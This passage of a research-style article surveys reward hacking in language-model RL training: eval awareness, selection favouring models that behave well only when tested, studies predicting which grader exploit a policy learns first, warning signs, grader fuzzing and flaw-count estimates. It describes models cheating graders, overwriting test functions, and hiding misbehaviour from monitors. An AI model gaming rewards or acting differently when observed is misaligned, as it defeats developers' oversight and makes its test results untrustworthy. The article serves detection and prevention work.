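The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes more direct evidence from an experiment in which researchers edited models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages in which a model wrote that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. Recognising a test therefore seems to have caused at least some of the good behaviour. It can also increase misbehaviour, since a model may treat an artificial task as a puzzle in which tricks are allowed.

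#### How tests select for test awareness

Developers use behaviour tests to decide which models to release and which training methods to keep. Suppose that, of 100 candidate models, 20 behave well everywhere, 78 cheat everywhere, and two cheat only when they see no sign of a test. A test that caught all cheating during testing would reject the 78 and pass the other 22. Models that behave well only when tested would then rise from 2% of the candidates to about 9% of those that passed, without any developer or model intending it.

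More tests of the same kind wouldn't lower that 9%, because the two models would pass them all. If models become better at recognising tests, there will be more than two such models.

Training can have the same effect even when developers don't choose between finished models. Suppose they penalise hacks in environments that look artificial. A policy that never hacks avoids every penalty, but so does one that hacks only in environments that look real, so which one training produces will depend on which the network learns more easily. In effect, the behaviour test has become another grader, with the flaw that a model can recognise it.

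The same process leaves rare flaws in a repaired reward. No published result shows that it explains the low hacking rates of the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, which may instead be better behaved. Their test scores would look much the same under either explanation.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a high rate, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

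Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. METR argues that testing a model before release can't establish whether it has merely become better at evading monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

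## Can the next flaw be predicted or found before the large run?

Before a large run, developers already have the policy and grader they plan to use, so they can measure both parts of a flaw's exposure without any training: how often the policy gives the bad answer and how often the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first.

### Which hack comes first

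The team used 14 kinds of junk answer to mathematics problems, including the lone brace, a fake system message and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They tested seven language models as graders, one at a time, giving each an example of every kind of junk on 471 problems to measure its false-positive rates.

The original policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so the team made them more frequent by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by junk. Each kind of junk made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so the same grader received the same junk at three different frequencies. Before starting RL, the team sampled each version 4,000 times on hard problems and 4,000 times on easy ones and recorded the exposures.

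Hacking took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In six more runs, the team planted only two kinds of junk, chosen so that one had higher exposure while the other had either a higher frequency or a higher false-positive rate.

| Prediction based on | First hack named correctly, main runs | First hack named correctly, runs with two planted kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
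| Frequency in the policy's answers alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

Exposure also roughly predicted when a hack would take hold. In the main runs, a hack with twice the exposure took hold in about half as many steps. Each hack had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time it took hold.

All the hacking happened on hard problems, of which the original policy solved about 17%. On easy problems, where it solved 76%, even hacks with high exposure did not spread. The vulnerable graders already accepted 61% to 67% of answers to the easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% for the hard ones, so under GRPO a junk answer that was accepted had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

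### What exposure implies for a larger run

Suppose the policy produces a junk answer once in 100,000 attempts and the grader accepts it 90% of the time. With the study's 256 attempts per step, the answer is rewarded about once in 434 steps. At that rate, a 300-step experiment would have about an even chance of never rewarding it, and 400 rewards would take about 174,000 steps. With 100 times as many attempts per step, 400 rewards would take about 1,740 steps.

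This calculation extrapolates far beyond the study. Of the hacks that took hold in the main runs, the one rewarded least often at the start earned 1.92 rewards per step, more than 800 times the rate in the example. Training also changes the rate. The first hacks earned rewards at 1.2 to 3.4 times their starting rate, and a similar increase would shorten the wait, perhaps to about 510 steps in the larger run. But planted junk tended to fade from the policy's answers when the grader didn't reward it, so a very rare hack might disappear before it earned enough rewards.

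The effect of extra samples is also uncertain, because the team never varied the number of attempts per step. Training usually averages over all the attempts in a step, so each reward has less weight when there are more attempts. The calculation is most useful for judging whether a policy will encounter the flaw, and less reliable for predicting how quickly the hack will spread afterwards.

Exposure is also a poor guide to what happens after the first hack. In four runs, exposure and false-positive rate had pointed to different planted answers. In three of these, the other answer took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The grader accepted this second answer more often. At the start, a hack competes mainly with answers that the grader rejects, so its frequency matters a great deal. Once the first hack fills most of each group, only an answer that the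 grader accepts more often can gain on it. A developer should therefore keep the whole list of false-positive rates, not just the top exposure.

To imitate a patch, the team repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of junk. Exposure correctly predicted the next hack in three. In the fourth, it predicted the fake system message, but a different hack won. The grader accepted that message 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers anyway, so the message gave little advantage. In the two runs where the rule blocked the hack that had originally won, the next hack arrived only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

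All of these results come from known kinds of junk that the team planted in one small model.

### Predicting when a known hack takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) argue in *SimHack* that the starting policy alone does not determine when hacking becomes dominant. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of attempts are hacks. In their main set of coding problems, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but doesn't show the function. The policy can earn the full reward for a wrong answer by writing its own version of run_tests() that approves it.

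Some policies that hacked more before RL took longer to reach onset. The team could also shift onset from the same starting policy by changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. More attempts per problem could make onset earlier, which supports the direction of the calculation above, though the team tried no more than 64.

For each problem, the simulator stores the chances that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It does not contain a language model. At each simulated step, it draws some attempts, calculates their rewards and adjusts the chances, including those for other problems. It estimates the size of these adjustments from real training runs.

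Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight different training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs of each recipe was off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between repeated runs. One of the eight recipes had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached half of attempts before the runs ended. Excluding that recipe raises the simulator's average error only to about 13%.

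The two studies mostly answer different questions. Lyu and colleagues compare hacks that compete within one run, with the same learning rate and problems. Deng and colleagues follow one known hack across runs with different learning rates and problems. The starting rate in Deng and colleagues' study also counts some failed attempts to hack, so it isn't quite the same as exposure. Lyu and colleagues' results also depended on the training recipe, since the same policies and graders led to hacking only on hard problems.

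The evidence on timing is somewhat mixed. Lyu and colleagues used the starting policy to forecast when hacks would take hold, but they kept the training settings fixed and their forecasts were loose. For one hack that took hold at step 60, the predicted range was steps 44 to 153. A developer could reasonably use exposure to decide which flaw to fix first and a simulator to compare training recipes.

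Small experiments by the company Prime Intellect show both influences. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden extra reward for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
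| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The experiment doesn't support Prime Intellect's broad conclusion that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The lowest three shares match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so they are very uncertain. Even "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in a run's 12,800 stories if its frequency had never changed, but a one-in-a-million hack probably wouldn't have appeared at all.

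In further runs, the model had to follow a set of writing rules while the hidden reward favoured the word "silver". The word took over after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at following the rules. It took over after 38 steps when the model earned credit only for satisfying every rule at once, which it almost never managed, and after 47 when the task was trivially easy. The easy-task result differs from Lyu and colleagues' result because "silver" added to the score of a perfect answer, whereas junk could never score higher than a correct solution.

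### Warning signs during training

If the hack is too rare to sample before the run, a team might still notice it becoming more likely. EleutherAI tried to measure this with importance sampling, a way of estimating rare events. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to write exploits, collected the openings of the copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. They weighted each resulting hack by p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing the opening and q is the copy's. If the original is a thousand times less likely than the copy to write an opening, a hack that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a hack.

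The method was tested on a model that was being gradually fine-tuned on 14 types of exploit, with other types used for the test. At the first checkpoint, the estimated hack rate was about one in 330 million, but the measured rate was about one in 3,400. The estimates became roughly right only once hacks were common enough to count directly.

This failed because the borrowed openings were about looking for exploits, but in most of its early hacks the model had just happened to write code that fooled the grader. At the third checkpoint in the comparison, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the 56 successful hacks contained no exploit-related words. Deliberate hacks became common only later.

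The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. From the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later appeared in more than 10% of attempts from ten in which it didn't. However, eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, which made them easy to tell apart from the six. EleutherAI also fine-tuned the models on examples instead of using RL, so it is unclear whether the trend would predict exploits in a real run.

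*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar early warning, a score meant to measure how far a policy has internalized the proxy reward. Among 200 checkpoints saved before hacking took hold, those with a high score that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts were hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. Those with a low score that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts reached only 25%. Twenty steps is enough warning to pause a run, but not enough to help decide whether to start one.

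### Attacking the grader on its own

A team can also look for false positives without involving the policy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing to graders. The method generates altered responses to tasks with known answers, such as a solution that mentions the right number but ends with a different one. It then runs both the grader and a stricter version of it on each response. Any response that only the ordinary grader accepts is a possible exploit.

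Ray tested simple graders with deliberate bugs. One accepted a math answer if the first number in the response was right, and it passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero. A check for contradictory answers made no difference. For code, no longer counting printed text as a correct result lowered the false-positive rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests lowered it to zero.

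These flaws were very easy to find. Given a fixed set of response templates, a search that used only the rewards found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, and within four in all 100. A small training run would have found them too. Fuzzing avoids the need for that run, but the test provides little evidence about whether fuzzing can find flaws that a small run would miss.

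Ray also tried math-verify, a widely available answer checker, which accepted ten of 60 responses that his stricter standard counted as wrong. A stricter checker accepted none of them and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could read only 76% of the responses, down from 90%. In a real training run, a grader that can't read unusual answers would penalise some correct ones.

Fuzzing can find a flaw only if one of the altered responses triggers it and the stricter grader rejects that response. It also measures only half of exposure, because it shows which bad answers the grader accepts but not which ones the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest fuzzing the grader first, then sampling the policy to see which of the accepted bad answers it writes.

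### Forecasting a known behaviour at larger scale

A test in which a bad behaviour never appears normally gives only an upper limit on how often it happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small sample by measuring how close each prompt came to producing the behaviour. A prompt that never produced it in testing may still have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

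Let p be that chance for a given prompt, and let ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the riskiest prompts, the share of prompts with a score above ψ approximately follows

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. The result is that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p for the riskiest one by the same factor.

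For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

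The team tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. It used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The team also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The largest extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000.

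To apply this method to reward hacking, a team could use training problems as the prompts, measure the chance of a known hack on each of 1,000 problems, and forecast the highest chance among 100,000. This would be useful because, in Deng and colleagues' simulator, hacks on a few problems can contribute a lot to the spread of hacking to others. But the forecast assumes that the new problems resemble the old ones and that the model stays the same. RL changes the model at every step, so the method can only estimate the risk at the start of training.

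### Estimating how many flaws remain

All of these methods start from a known hack or a list of suspicious answers. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't, but it covers only the next attempt. A related formula estimates how many new things a whole second sample will reveal. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell its best-known use. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The answer, which I. J. Good and George Toulmin later improved, is

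118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

The same reasoning works for flaws. Suppose a flaw should turn up λ times on average in the first sample, and the second sample is t times as large. The chance that the first sample misses it and the second finds it is

e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ)(tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …).

But e^(−λ)λ^i/i! is the chance of seeing the flaw exactly i times in the first sample. Adding up over all flaws, and writing Φᵢ for the number of kinds of hack that turned up exactly i times, gives the Good–Toulmin estimate:

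new kinds of hack ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

Suppose a team stops training, samples 10,000 attempts, and finds six kinds of hack once, three kinds twice and two kinds three times. Another 10,000 attempts should reveal about 6 − 3 + 2 = 5 new kinds.

Suppose the team wants to know about 90,000 further attempts, which would make ten times as many in total. With t = 9, the estimate is 54 − 243 + 1,458 = 1,269 new kinds. If one of the hacks seen three times had turned up a fourth time, the estimate would be −6,021. The powers of t magnify small chance differences in the sample, so the formula is useless for jumps of this size. For a second sample of the same size as the first, the same difference would have changed the estimate only from five to three.

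*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that when the second sample is no larger than the first, no method can improve on Good–Toulmin's worst-case error by more than a factor of two. For larger second samples, statisticians shrink the later terms of the formula. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that this works until the second sample is roughly log n times as large as the first, where n is the size of the first, and that no method can do much better for every possible population. If the second sample is t times as large as the first, the squared error, as a share of its largest possible value, falls roughly as n^(−1/t). Ignoring constants, the error for 10,000 attempts is 1% at t = 2 but 36% at t = 9, compared with at most 25% from always guessing half the maximum.

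A team can extrapolate further only by assuming how the rates of the rarer flaws are distributed. If each tenfold band of rates contains the same number of flaws, as in the software model's k·ln(s) result, the six hacks seen once suggest 6·ln(10), or about 14, new ones. This estimate is sensible, but it depends as much on the assumption as on the data.

### When prediction fails

A developer who can't predict the next flaw can have a stronger optimiser look for ways to exploit the reward before the large run. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which some AI agents tried to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks while others repaired the tasks. The agents found 323 hackable tasks, about one in six. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using similar agents over several rounds of repair before training two language models. During training, a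 grader gave no reward to attempts it confirmed as hacks, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of all attempts. The screening probably helped, but there was no run without it for comparison, and the 2% figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

Auditing training environments before a run doesn't find every flaw. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run, even though the developers had audited the environments beforehand. Some fixes were for tasks that didn't work, and others closed leaks, such as feedback that included the names of hidden tests. The report does not give the number of flaws the first audit removed, so it's hard to judge how much worse the run would have been without it.

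An attacking agent can also waste effort. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate searches can turn up behaviour too rare to matter and miss behaviour they weren't set up to find. An agent looking for clever exploits might overlook hacks like EleutherAI's accidental early ones. The attacks also use computing power, people have to spend time checking the findings, and a stricter grader might reject good answers.

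A second measure of quality, kept out of training, helps detect hacks that were not caught beforehand. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a rule-based checker compared answers with the known solutions but never affected the reward. It agreed with a blind human check on 195 of 200 answers, and all five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format. Without the checker, the team could not have distinguished a successful hack from a correct solution. Such a measure would also reveal over-optimisation.

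This is unusually easy in mathematics. For software, the audit of coding environments cites a study in which a language model identified malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy. Human reviewers do better, but to be 95% sure of catching a hack that appears in 0.1% of attempts, they would have to read about 3,000 long coding transcripts, and doing that after every few hundred training steps would be a serious burden.

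If developers add the second measure to the reward, it becomes another grader. Deng and colleagues warn that training against a hack monitor may teach a model to hide its hacks. Developers can reduce this risk by using the measure only to decide when to stop and investigate.

Developers can also scale up in smaller steps and repeat the measurements each time. Some evidence suggests that measurements carry over moderate increases. Deng and colleagues' predictions held across a roughly sevenfold increase in model size, for a hack they already knew about, and Good–Toulmin works well for a doubling of the sample size. The measurements need repeating because, in the takeovers Lyu and colleagues reported, the exposures recorded at the start could be out of date within tens of steps. Sampling the policy again takes little compute, since the 4,000 answers used for each estimate were about 5% as many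 as in one training run.

A team can look for flaws by training at intermediate sizes before the large run, but repeating the training from the start each time takes much more compute. Suppose a reward worked in a run that used one unit of compute, and the team wants to do a run that uses 16. If it doubles the size each time and restarts from the original policy, it first needs runs of 2, 4 and 8 units, which together use almost 90% as much compute as the final run. If it instead continues each run from the last one, the extra work is mostly the checks, but the policy keeps any habit of hacking it has learned. We found no experiment comparing one large jump with several small ones, so it isn't known how many more flaws the extra runs would catch.
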